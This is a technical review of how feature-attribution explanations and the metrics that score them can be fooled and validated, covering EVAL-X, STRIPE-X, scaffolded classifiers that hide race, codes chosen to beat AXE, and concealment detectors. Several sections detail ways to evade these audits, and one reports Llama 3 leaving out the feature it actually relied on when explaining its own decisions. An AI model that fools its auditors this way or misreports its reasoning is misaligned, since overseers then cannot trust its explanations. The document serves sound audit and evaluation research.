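*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that such codes can arise without any intention to deceive. The paper studied L2X, an explainer that trains two networks together. One selects a few pixels, and the other classifies the picture from those pixels alone. On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per picture. The value of one pixel reveals very little about a digit, but there are 784 pixels to choose from and only ten digits, so the selecting network could recognise the digit itself and encode it in the pixel's position.

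Their proposed detector, EVAL-X, works in two steps:

1. Train an evaluator to predict the label from inputs in which each feature is hidden at random with probability one half. Chance decides what is hidden, so the pattern of hidden features contains no code to learn.
2. Give the evaluator only the features that the explainer selected, and measure its accuracy.

Accuracy for L2X's single pixels fell to 11.4%, about the same as guessing. Remove and retrain (ROAR) lacks this protection because it trains its new model on inputs the explainer has edited, so the new model can learn the code.

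Jethani and colleagues also built an explainer, REAL-X, which selects features using a predictor trained in the same way as the evaluator. It scored 86.7% on the digits under EVAL-X, far above the others. Some of this advantage arises because REAL-X optimises nearly the same quantity that EVAL-X measures. Two radiologists also preferred its selections on chest X-rays, but this is evidence only that the selections are plausible.

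### Codes that pass EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues then designed codes to pass EVAL-X. They counted a code as detected if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the classifier's. Their movie-review classifier was 92.5% accurate, so a code passed if the evaluator's accuracy was at least 82.5%.

Their simpler code uses only the predicted label and word counts from the training data. If the classifier predicts "positive", the explanation lists the words in the review that are most typical of positive reviews. Its score depends on how many words it may list:

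| Words in the explanation | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

The code fails with one or five words and narrowly passes with ten. That last result varied by about 5 points between five versions of the evaluator, so the code would probably have failed on some of them.

It is debatable whether EVAL-X's score is wrong here. A word like "superb" is evidence that a review is positive, and EVAL-X measures how well the selected words predict the label. But a classifier that decided by the reviewer's name would get the same ten words if it made the same predictions. A good score therefore gives no information about what the classifier relied on, which is what an auditor wants to know.

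The other code targets the evaluator. An adversary who has a copy of it can try the words of a review one at a time and report any word for which the evaluator outputs the classifier's predicted label. If every review contains such a word, the evaluator's accuracy equals the classifier's. Keeping the evaluator secret helps a little. When Hsia and colleagues trained four substitute evaluators and let them vote, one-word explanations scored 84.0% against a classifier accuracy of 89.0%. Ten-word explanations scored 80.0% against 92.5%, which counts as detected, and fifty-word explanations narrowly avoided detection with 83.0%.

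### A definition of encoding and a stricter score

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave the idea a precise form. Let $v$ be the set of features an explanation selects, $x_v = a$ their values, and $E_v$ an indicator that equals 1 when the explainer selects exactly this set. An explanation encodes if, for some explanations that actually occur, the label $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once we know the values. Typically this means that

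$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a).$$

The choice of features then reveals something about the label that their values don't.

Their main example can be restated in terms of loans. Half of a lender's applicants apply online and half at a branch. Online, the decision follows debt in 90% of cases, with high debt leading to refusal. At the branch, it follows income in 90% of cases. Debt, income and channel are independent coin flips. Suppose the explainer names debt for online applicants and income for branch applicants, but never the channel.

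If we know only that an applicant has high debt, the chance of refusal is 0.7, the average of 0.9 online and 0.5 at the branch. If we also know that the explainer selected debt, we can infer that she applied online, so the chance is 0.9. Unlike the explanation about hair colour, this one names a feature that did matter for her, but it still encodes because it leaves out where she applied, which is the feature that made debt matter.

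Puli and colleagues score explanations by EVAL-X's average log-probability for the correct label, where values closer to zero are better. They then subtract a penalty for encoding:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}_\alpha = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\phi, \qquad \phi = \mathbb{E}\bigl[I(E_v;\,y \mid x_v = a)\bigr].$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $\phi$ is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. With $\alpha = 20$, the value used in their experiments, the loan example works out as follows:

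| Explanation | $\phi$ | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel, plus whichever of debt and income applies | 0 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| Only whichever of debt and income applies | 0.102 | −0.441 | −2.476 |
| Always debt | 0 | −0.611 | −0.611 |
| Always channel | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Puli and colleagues prove that explanations with the optimal EVAL-X score never encode, a property they call *weak detection*. The full explanation gets this optimal score. Weak detection doesn't help much when explanations are limited to one feature, because the full explanation is then unavailable and the encoding explanation scores best. *Strong detection* requires every non-encoding explanation to score above every encoding one. EVAL-X doesn't meet this requirement, and ROAR doesn't meet even the requirement for weak detection.

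For any pair of an encoding and a non-encoding explanation, STRIPE-X scores the non-encoding one higher if $\alpha$ is large enough. The value needed depends on the pair. In the loan example, anything above about 2.5 is enough, but a fainter code would need more, and no single value is sure to work for every possible code. The score for guessing from the overall label frequencies (−0.693 here) also serves as a fixed threshold. A non-encoding explanation never scores below it, so any explanation that does must encode. Both results assume exact probabilities, but in practice trained networks estimate them. A large $\alpha$ magnifies the estimation errors, so a non-encoding explanation can still score badly.

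The guarantee doesn't cover faithfulness. An attribution that always names job tenure for the race-only lender encodes nothing, because the chosen feature never varies. The EVAL-X part of the score would still rank it below one that names race, provided the tester used the model's decisions as the labels, which the method allows. But if tenure were a perfect proxy for race, the two attributions would tie, as they do under AXE.

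Puli and colleagues also tested the scores on composite pictures in which a colour patch determined which of two animal photographs set the label. Under EVAL-X, an explanation that showed only the photograph that set the label scored −0.41, better than the −0.61 for always showing the same photograph. Under STRIPE-X, the first explanation scored −0.87 and the second −0.61, which reversed the order. When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it produced the first explanation, which is an encoding one, for every picture, although Jethani and colleagues had designed it to avoid encoding.

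Language models can also produce codes. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to classify short reviews and list every word it had relied on. Each review contained two adjectives and ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". In over 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that described the film but left out the ending, even though the ending determined which adjective applied.

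Common explainers can leak information too. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath argue in *Don't be fooled* (2023) that SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM attributions can make a class look more likely than it is, because these methods explain whichever class the user selects. For the review "great acting, dull plot", the top word would be "great" if the user asked about "positive" and "dull" if the user asked about "negative". The top word therefore reveals which class the user selected, so an auditor may find a code that nobody planted.

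### Saliency maps that people can't interpret

In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) claim to fool the insertion and deletion metrics with a method called SHAPE. It applies 6,000 random masks to a picture, each showing about 10% of the pixels. A pixel's importance is the average change in the predicted class's probability over the masks that hide it. They compared SHAPE with Grad-CAM, its refinement Grad-CAM++, and RISE, which averages the class's probability over the masks that *show* a pixel. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

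| Score and network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | RISE | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, ResNet50 | 0.684 | 0.712 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Insertion, ResNet101 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.788 | 0.844 |
| Insertion, VGG16 | 0.614 | 0.642 | 0.755 | 0.731 |
| Deletion, ResNet50 | 0.223 | 0.209 | 0.091 | 0.104 |
| Deletion, ResNet101 | 0.174 | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.088 |
| Deletion, VGG16 | 0.118 | 0.134 | 0.099 | 0.101 |

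SHAPE scored better than both versions of Grad-CAM on every network and about the same as RISE. But its maps are mostly blotches scattered over the picture, often outside the object. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the metrics are unreliable and that new ones should match people's opinions.

The result shows that an implausible map can score well. This isn't a fault in a metric of faithfulness, because a metric that followed people's opinions would measure plausibility. No one knows which pixels these networks relied on, and a network may well use the background. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the maps as faithful to the model. They also say that people can't understand the maps, but this is their own judgement, since they report no user study.

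SHAPE is also less adversarial than it sounds. Let $f$ be the class's probability for the whole picture and $p$ the share of masks that show a given pixel. Let $R$ be the average probability over the masks that show the pixel and $H$ the average over those that hide it. The average over all masks, $A = pR + (1-p)H$, is the same for every pixel. If "change" means a fall in probability, SHAPE's score is

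$$f - H = f - \frac{A}{1-p} + \frac{p}{1-p}\,R.$$

Only the last term varies between pixels, and $R$ is RISE's score, so SHAPE and RISE would rank the pixels identically if they used the same masks, and enough of them. The published differences must come from the settings, from chance, or from ignoring the sign of changes. Since $p$ is 0.1, the formula multiplies $R$ by only 1/9, so random errors could be larger than the real differences between pixels. This may be why the maps look patchy.

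SHAPE therefore scores well for much the same reason as RISE. Like insertion and deletion, it measures how the network responds to pictures with missing pixels. That doesn't make its maps faithful, because the network may handle complete pictures differently. The X-ray network from the previous section, which relied on a known patch of noise, could help show whether the scores are misleading. If SHAPE's map missed the patch and still scored better than a map of the patch, the metrics' ranking would be wrong.

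### Choosing the evaluator's settings

An adversary who runs the evaluation can change its settings instead of the model or the attribution. As the first section described, Wickstrøm and colleagues moved layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) from last place to first on handwritten digits by replacing removed pixels with blur instead of noise. For each explainer, they also searched 18 combinations of settings for the one that most improved its score relative to the other two explainers. The combinations came from three ways of replacing pixels, three numbers of pixels to remove at a time, and the option of rescaling the attributions, all common in published work.

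On chest X-rays for pneumonia, any of the three explainers could win. Lower scores are better.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient map | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient map | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Some of the winning margins are tiny, but a company advertising its explainer could still report that it came first. The search had less effect on ImageNet photographs and small pictures of clothing, where the gradient map stayed first whichever explainer the researchers tried to favour.

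Changes in how the explainers rank are better evidence than changes in the size of their scores. Wickstrøm and colleagues also report large improvements for single explainers, such as a drop from 25.20 to 7.86 for LRP on the digits. The starting settings remove 28 of a picture's 784 pixels at a time, which takes 28 steps. If the score adds up one probability per step, it can't exceed 28 with these settings, yet some scores with other settings are above 50. The scale therefore seems to depend on the number of steps, so removing more pixels at a time would lower the score even if the attribution were no better. Comparisons within a row of the table don't have this problem.

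Their remedy is to rank the explainers under every accepted combination of settings and average the ranks. This makes it harder for an explainer to come first because of one favorable combination, but it takes a lot of computation, and someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable. The result also depends on which explainers are compared. The published averages are hard to interpret. For LRP on the pneumonia pictures, they show no variation in rank between settings, although the table above has it in both first and last place. Even a correct average would show only which explainer does well under most of the accepted settings, so a flaw shared by most of those settings would also affect the average.

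### Scoring well on AXE with irrelevant features

AXE seems safe from the wrapper because it never runs the model on edited inputs. But Rawal and colleagues let each record have its own top features, so the choice of features could serve as a code. The following hypothetical calculation applies the idea behind Hsia and colleagues' code for a known evaluator.

A lender refuses applicants by race alone. Its table also has $m$ columns that have nothing to do with race. AXE uses one feature per applicant, so an attribution to race would score 1. To hide race, the lender runs AXE's nearest-neighbours prediction for each applicant with each irrelevant column in turn. It then names any column whose prediction matches the decision. If each column gives the right prediction half the time, independently of the others, the lender fails only when all $m$ are wrong:

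$$\mathrm{AXE} = 1 - 0.5^m.$$

| Columns to choose from | Irrelevant columns (right 50% of the time) | Weak proxies (right 70% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.910 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

With ten columns, the score is 0.999, although none of the attributions includes race. Even the five-column score of 0.969 is higher than 0.955, the lowest score race received in the scaffold experiment. The code could therefore make AXE fail the pass condition.

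The 50% figure assumes that the lender refuses about half its applicants, and independence requires the columns to make different mistakes. Suppose instead that it refuses 20%. If $k$ is large, nearly every irrelevant column predicts approval for everyone. All the columns are then wrong about the same refused applicants, so having more of them doesn't help, and the score stays near 0.8. With $k = 1$ the predictions vary more. A column is right about an approved applicant with probability 0.8 and about a refused one with probability 0.2, so ten columns give

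$$1 - \bigl(0.8 \times 0.2^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.8^{10}\bigr) \approx 0.979.$$

Yes-or-no columns would probably work less well than columns with many distinct values, because large groups of applicants would share the same neighbours and the same prediction.

The lender must also know which records AXE will use as neighbours. An irrelevant column gives the right answer only by chance, so a column that works for those records can't be expected to work for others. If the auditor collects the attributions first and then looks for neighbours in a fresh sample, the expected score falls back to 0.5.

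A fresh sample wouldn't stop a lender that used weak proxies. Suppose each column predicts the decision correctly for 70% of applicants because it is loosely related to race, and the columns' errors are independent. The relationship also holds in the fresh sample, so the lender can again choose, for each applicant, a column that predicts the decision correctly. Five such columns are enough to score 0.998 (last column of the table), although naming any one of them for everyone would score no more than 0.7.

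The auditor could eliminate the code by requiring the same top features for every applicant. But credit-denial notices must be able to give different people different reasons, and this requirement would prevent that. She could instead measure the code as Puli and colleagues do, by comparing how well the decision can be predicted from a column's value alone and from the value plus the fact that the lender named that column. For the weak proxies, the figure is about 70% with the value alone and nearly 100% with both.

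The simplest protection is for the auditor to run a standard explainer herself, so that the lender can't pick a column for each applicant. The lender could still try to influence the explainer through a scaffolded classifier. With a single foil, as in the published attacks, the explainer attributes nearly every prediction to the same irrelevant feature, and AXE gives these attributions a low score. To reproduce the code, the harmless rule would have to use a different column for each applicant, and the explainer would have to identify the right one every time. That would be much harder than writing a list of attributions by hand.

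## Turning manipulated cases into a validation of a metric

AXE passed all ten scaffold cases, but a lender can still push AXE's score close to 1 with columns unrelated to race. A metric that works against one kind of deception can fail against another, so a validation needs several kinds of case. It also needs controls, because a metric can pass a case for reasons unrelated to what the model used.

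### The procedure

The tester first writes down what counts as reliance. For credit decisions, she can ask, as in the earlier section, which feature would change the decision if it alone were changed in a given real record.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) illustrates why she should settle this first. It examines methods that score how much each passage in a prompt contributed to a language model's answer. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on known documents to control what the models had already learned. If a model already knows what a passage says, deleting the passage may not change the answer, and the passage gets a score near zero. They count this as a failure because the passage supports the answer, and they point out that metrics based on deletion can't detect it. A tester who says a model relies on a passage only if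 deleting it would change the answer would call the same score correct. Both definitions of reliance are reasonable, but a tester who chooses between them after seeing the results can make a metric pass or fail at will.

Next she builds the cases, which should include at least scaffolded classifiers, networks with false gradients, and attributions computed from a biased comparison sample. Within each kind, she should vary whatever affected earlier results, such as whether the protected attribute is binary or continuous, how closely the foil follows it, and whether the rule uses one feature or two. She then runs the earlier ground-truth checks and drops the records on which the model didn't follow the intended rule.

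For each remaining record, she writes a correct attribution and a misleading one. She also needs honest models for comparison. Suppose the manipulated model decides by race and hides this behind job tenure. She builds an honest model with the same race rule and another honest model that decides by tenure, then scores both attributions on all three. The pattern of results suggests why a metric fails:

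| Race rule, manipulated | Race rule, honest | Tenure rule, honest | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | The metric follows what the model used |
| fail | pass | pass | The manipulation misled the metric |
| fail | fail | pass | The metric misses race even in an honest model |
| pass | pass | fail | The metric favours race whatever the model uses |

The ten-case experiment used only manipulated models, so it can't show whether scaffolding caused all of PGI's failures or whether PGI would also have done poorly on a race rule without scaffolding. The second possibility is realistic for COMPAS, because a little noise rarely flips a yes-or-no feature.

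A random attribution is another easy control, and any useful metric should score it below the correct one. Incomplete and padded attributions are harder to tell from the correct one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applies this idea to metrics for a different kind of explanation, short descriptions of what activates a neuron. If a neuron responds to pets, "dog" is too narrow a description and "animal" is too broad. Recall, the share of activating pictures that fit the description, gives "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by removing half of the correct labels or adding wrong ones, and only five passed both tests. They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient.

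The same tests apply to attributions. If a rule uses only race and gender, an attribution that names just race is incomplete, and one that also names job tenure, which the rule doesn't use, is padded. Both should score lower than the attribution that names exactly race and gender.

In the last control, the tester attacks the metric itself, either by searching for the wrong attribution with the highest score or by training the model to respond to the metric's edits, as in the previous section. She should report what she needed to know for the attack, such as which records AXE would use as neighbours.

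Before scoring anything, the tester fixes the metric's settings, including the amount of noise, the replacement values, the number of top features and the treatment of ties. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) identify two more choices that can distort an evaluation. One is how the tester processes the attributions afterwards, for instance by dropping their signs, and the other is which of the model's predictions the attributions explain. If she tunes any of these, she should use separate cases from other datasets.

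Finally, she scores every pair and reports the results separately for each type of manipulation. A metric that passes 45 of 50 cases has a 90% pass rate, but it may have failed all five cases with a biased comparison sample, which an auditor whose data comes from the company needs to know.

### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced diagnosticity as a way to count a metric's successes. Let $u \succ v$ mean that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ mean that the metric $F$ scores $u$ as more faithful. Then

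$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v) \approx \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbf{1}\bigl[u \succ_F v\bigr],$$

where $Z$ is a set of pairs in which $u$ is known to be the more faithful explanation.

Chan and colleagues had no pairs with a known answer. They took $u$ from real explainers, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, and made $v$ by giving every word a random score. The table shows the average results on three text datasets, with 8,000 pairs for each dataset and model. The models are BERT, the language model from the earlier section, and a smaller convolutional network (CNN).

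| Metric | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity (does the probability rise as more important words return?) | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation between a word's importance and the output without it | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words to delete before the decision flips | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Does deleting the top word flip the decision? | 8.1% | 10.5% |

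They recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need at most five model runs per text, while monotonicity and the correlation metric need one run for every word.

These figures assume that the explainers are more faithful than random scores. Chan and colleagues prove that if this assumption is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$. If the explainers were worse than random in 20% of the pairs, the true figure for comprehensiveness on BERT could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. On a manipulated model, an explainer can be less faithful than random scores. LIME gives race a score of zero when it explains a scaffolded classifier, while a random attribution over ten features ranks race first about one time in ten. A metric would then pass the test by scoring LIME above the random attribution. Hand-written pairs on checked cases avoid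 this problem because the tester knows which attribution is correct.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports much lower average diagnosticity scores, 0.394 and 0.349 for normalised versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Its own softer versions of the two metrics reached 0.529 and 0.462. Two of its four datasets also appear in the study by Chan and colleagues, so the choice of data is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Diagnosticity depends on the exact version of the metric, which is another reason to fix the settings in advance.

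Ties can also make a metric look much worse than it is. AXE gives each record either 1 or 0. In the COMPAS case with one foil, aimed at LIME, race averaged 0.992 and the foil 0.739. Race can win outright only on the 26.1% of records where the foil gives the wrong prediction, so AXE's diagnosticity is at most 26%, even though its averages clearly favour race. If each tie counts as half a success, the figure becomes

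$$0.5 + \frac{0.992 - 0.739}{2} \approx 0.63.$$

A metric that scored explanations 1 or 0 by coin toss would win outright only 25% of the time, so 50% is the wrong baseline for metrics with yes-or-no scores. The tester should report wins, ties and losses separately, and can also compare these metrics' average scores over batches of, say, 100 records. AXE should win almost every batch in this case.

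### Editing a model so that an explanation becomes false

Random scores don't work as unfaithful explanations when the explanation is text, because nobody would mistake random words for a reason. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, solve this by editing the facts stored in a language model. They edit one copy of the model to say that Rihanna is a researcher and another to say that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

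*Causal diagnosticity* is the share of such pairs in which the metric gives the faithful explanation the higher score. If $\bar M$ is the edited copy under test, $\bar\varepsilon_i$ the explanation that fits it and $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ the one that fits the other copy,

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\bigl[F_{\bar M}(\bar\varepsilon_i) > F_{\bar M}(\tilde\varepsilon_i)\bigr].$$

In the main experiment, Zaman and Srivastava made the edits by adding the false facts to the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves so that each matched its edit. They tested Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) on four tasks. Each cell below gives the score for Qwen, then for Gemma. The metrics apply to reasoning that the model reads before it answers.

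| Metric | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing (reword the reasoning) | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| Filler tokens (replace it with dots) | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Early answering (cut it short) | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
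| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| CC-SHAP (compare the words behind the answer with those behind the reasoning) | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric. It scored slightly above 0.5 in all eight measurements (four tasks with two models), and the difference was significant in five. Filler tokens had the highest score on fact checking with Qwen and the lowest with Gemma, so testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. No metric did significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions, but that task had only 200 pairs, so a score had to reach roughly 0.57 to be significant.

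CC-SHAP's 0.939 on analogies is less impressive than it looks. Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits by measuring whether the faithful explanation was more predictable to the edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was for fact checking, but less than half the time for analogies, so many of the analogy pairs may have the wrong explanation labeled as faithful. The analogy pairs also always contrast a sentence about capitals with one about cities. A metric that scores one type of sentence higher gets close to 0 or 1 without responding to the edit.

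Scoring both explanations on both copies would remove this kind of bias, because a metric that always scored the same sentence higher would be right on only one copy. The analogy task doesn't allow this, because the sentence about cities is true in both copies. It is easy with tabular models, since the honest race model and the honest tenure model above form such a pair.

Two more metrics, which test explanations written after the answer, scored between 0 and 0.077. Both give yes-or-no verdicts, so their low scores are probably mostly due to ties. Turning the filler-token metric into a yes-or-no verdict had the same effect, lowering its score on fact checking with Qwen from 0.824 to 0.008. The researchers conclude that graded scores are more diagnostic. Graded scores do contain more information, but a score of 0.008 means that the metric failed to rank the cases, not that it ranked them backwards.

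### Checks that don't use a correct answer

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that researchers can test whether a metric is reliable without knowing the correct explanation, but not whether it is valid. Their framework, MetaQuantus, changes the input or the network's weights and recomputes the metric's scores. The scores and the ranking of explainers should stay the same after a tiny change that leaves the prediction the same. If the change is large enough to alter the prediction, the scores should shift and get worse. They call this second property "reactivity to adversary", although the adversary is random noise, not someone trying to deceive. The final score is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1.

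On ImageNet, pixel-flipping, a form of deletion curve, averaged 0.698. Faithfulness correlation, which checks whether removing random groups of pixels changes the output in line with their attributed importance, averaged 0.480. Hedström and colleagues note that none of the ten metrics they tested was perfect, but their formula makes a perfect score almost impossible. One of the four numbers in the formula is the average p-value from a test for differences after a tiny change. When there is no systematic difference, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. Most of the published values are close to 0.5, so even a very good metric would score only about 0.875.

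*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) tests metrics by keeping the model fixed and damaging the explanation. The explanations describe an image classifier's decision through concepts such as colours or object parts, each with an importance score. Kumar and Ahuja randomise an explanation more and more and check whether its measured faithfulness falls. They report that only their own metric, SURF, passes. SURF rebuilds the model's outputs from the concepts with a simple linear formula and measures the error over all classes. Two earlier metrics ignore the importance scores, so even completely random scores would not affect them.

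The claim that only SURF passes seems to cover few metrics, since Kumar and Ahuja chose not to compare SURF with deletion metrics, which they consider unreliable, partly because of the scaffolding attack. Still, the check is a quick way to find metrics that ignore part of an explanation. For example, it would show that randomising the signs does not change the AXE score.

Neither approach can detect a metric that consistently favours a wrong attribution. Suppose a metric that measures how closely an attribution matches the plain gradient is applied to a network with false gradients. Tiny changes would probably leave its scores almost the same, random weights would disrupt them, and randomised attributions would score worse. The metric could therefore do well on both checks while giving the false map a perfect score. These checks are useful for ruling out metrics and choosing settings before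 the tester builds manipulated cases, but passing them doesn't show that a metric measures faithfulness.

### Planted features that nobody tried to hide

A tester can also know the correct attribution without deception, by planting a feature that the model has to use. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) does this by reassigning a dataset's labels so that the original features predict them less well, then adding a new feature, such as a watermark, that does predict them. If the labels are coin flips and only the watermark reveals them, a model that ignores the watermark would be right half the time. A model with 95% accuracy must therefore be using the watermark for at least 90% of the pictures, and the correct attribution for those pictures is the region that the watermark changed.

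The benchmark by Yang and colleagues plants a backdoor, a trigger that makes the network predict a chosen class. The earlier *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compares pairs of models and pairs of inputs for which the relative importance of a feature is known. This design suits testing metrics because the same attribution should score higher on the model that relies more on the feature it highlights. *AttributionLab* (2023) goes further by making the whole setting synthetic. This makes the correct attribution more certain, but the paper acknowledges that the setting can look primitive compared with real data.

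Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. Baer (2026) warns that planting can leave other clues to the class, and this may happen in the example supplied with *xaitimesynth*, Baer's software package for planting patterns in artificial time series. In that example, one class has a single positive bump, the other has an oscillation that averages to zero, and the software then standardises the series. If it standardises each series separately, subtracting the average pushes the background below zero only in the class with the bump. A model could then recognise the class from points outside the planted window, and the tester would mark an attribution that correctly highlighted those points as wrong.

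Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid this by deriving the ground truth from the trained model. They remove one part of an input, such as a bird's wings, and record how much the output changes. The method builds on an earlier benchmark that included birds with missing parts in the training data so that the edited pictures would not be off-manifold. The paper applies the method to silhouettes, time series and tables to compare explainers, not metrics.

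The results for tables repeat a problem from the first section. Each feature has 101 possible values from 0 to 1, and the correct importance is the change in output when the feature drops by one step. A gradient measures almost the same thing, so gradients had a similarity of 0.980 with the reference, against 0.601 for KernelSHAP and 0.560 for LIME. Their high score shows that the reference resembles a gradient, but it doesn't show that gradients are the best explainer for tables. On the silhouettes, the way explanations were compared mattered as much as the reference. LIME came last of six explainers on similarity (0.293) but first on a measure of how well it separated important pixels from random ones (0.932).

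Planted features are easier to build than manipulated models and closer to ordinary use. But like the toy loan model, they can't show whether a metric measures how correct an explanation is or only how closely it matches a good explainer's output. The table compares planted features with the other kinds of case.

| Kind of case | Fault it can expose | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Altered dataset or backdoor | Giving no credit for a feature the model clearly uses | Copying an explainer that works on honest models |
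| Synthetic data with interventions | Getting the order or size of several features' importance wrong | Sharing the reference's definition of importance |
| Scaffolded classifier | Depending on the model's response to artificial records | Confusing race with a close proxy |
| Network with false gradients | Depending on very small changes to the input | Failing when a manipulator also controls the response to large changes |
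| Biased comparison sample | Using replacement values that the company chose | Any fault unrelated to the sample |
| Attack on the metric | Rewarding irrelevant features that carry a code | Failures that arise without an attack |

### How much ten cases can show

AXE's ten passes out of ten don't establish that it would pass nearly every case. The exact 95% interval for its true pass rate extends down to 69%, because at that rate it would still pass ten independent cases in a row 2.5% of the time ($0.69^{10} \approx 0.025$). The last column below shows how often a metric with random scores would do at least as well.

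| Metric | Cases passed | 95% interval for the pass rate | Chance of doing as well with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% | 0.02% |
| PGI | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% | 8% |
| PGU | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 88% |

AXE clearly did better than chance, while PGI's result is compatible with chance and PGU's is typical of a metric with random scores. The evidence that AXE is better than PGI is weaker than the totals imply, because the two metrics had different results in only three cases. All three favoured AXE, but if the metrics were equally good, three such cases would all favour the same one a quarter of the time. AXE and PGU differed in seven cases, for which the corresponding probability is 1.6%.

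The calculation also treats the cases as independent, although the ten classifiers share three datasets. Adding a second foil never changed whether PGI passed, so the four pairs of classifiers that differ only in the number of foils may add little independent evidence. Counting each pair as one case leaves six cases, and six passes out of six give AXE an interval of 54% to 100%. Counting each dataset as one case widens the interval to 29% to 100%. Scoring more applicants wouldn't narrow these intervals, because it makes the average for each classifier more precise without adding classifiers.

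To show that a metric passes at least 90% of cases, a tester would need 36 independent cases with no failures. Even then, the result would apply only to the type of case tested. Testing AXE on scaffolded classifiers, however many, would not show how it handles a close proxy or an attribution written to exploit AXE itself.

### Scoring an explanation or detecting concealment

A metric scores one attribution, but an auditor may want to know whether the lender is hiding anything. Carmichael and Scheirer address this with CAD-Detect (CAD stands for conditional anomaly detection), which uses the comparison with similar records described earlier. The auditor needs only the model's final decisions and her own set of real records.

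For each record $x$, she finds the nearest neighbours in her set and separates those with the same decision from those with the other decision. If their typical distances from $x$ are $d_{\text{same}}$ and $d_{\text{other}}$, the record's score is

$$s(x) = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}.$$

A low score means the most similar people got the opposite decision. Suppose a lender refuses a Black applicant. Her refused neighbours are at a distance of 0.2 and her approved neighbours are at 0.8, so her score is 0.8. LIME then makes an artificial copy of her record with about the same distances, but the harmless rule approves it, so the copy's score is only 0.2.

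CAD-Detect compares the scores of real records with those of the explainer's artificial records, using the area under each cumulative curve. For scores between 0 and 1, this area is one minus the average, so the method in effect compares two averages. If the harmless rule gives an unexpected decision to half of the artificial records, their average in this example is 0.5, compared with 0.8 for real records. The auditor flags the model if the gap exceeds a threshold.

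The threshold needs its own validation, because an honest model may also behave oddly on artificial records. The tester can reuse her cases for this and report the share of manipulated models that the detector flags and the share of honest ones it flags by mistake. CAD-Detect can't detect a biased comparison sample or a coded attribution, because neither changes the model.

A metric and a detector can also disagree when both are right. A classifier built to fool LIME usually doesn't fool SHAP, which still ranks race first. A good metric should give SHAP's attribution a high score, while a good detector should still flag the classifier. If the model has not been manipulated but the explainer is poor, the metric should give the attribution a low score and the detector should not flag the model.

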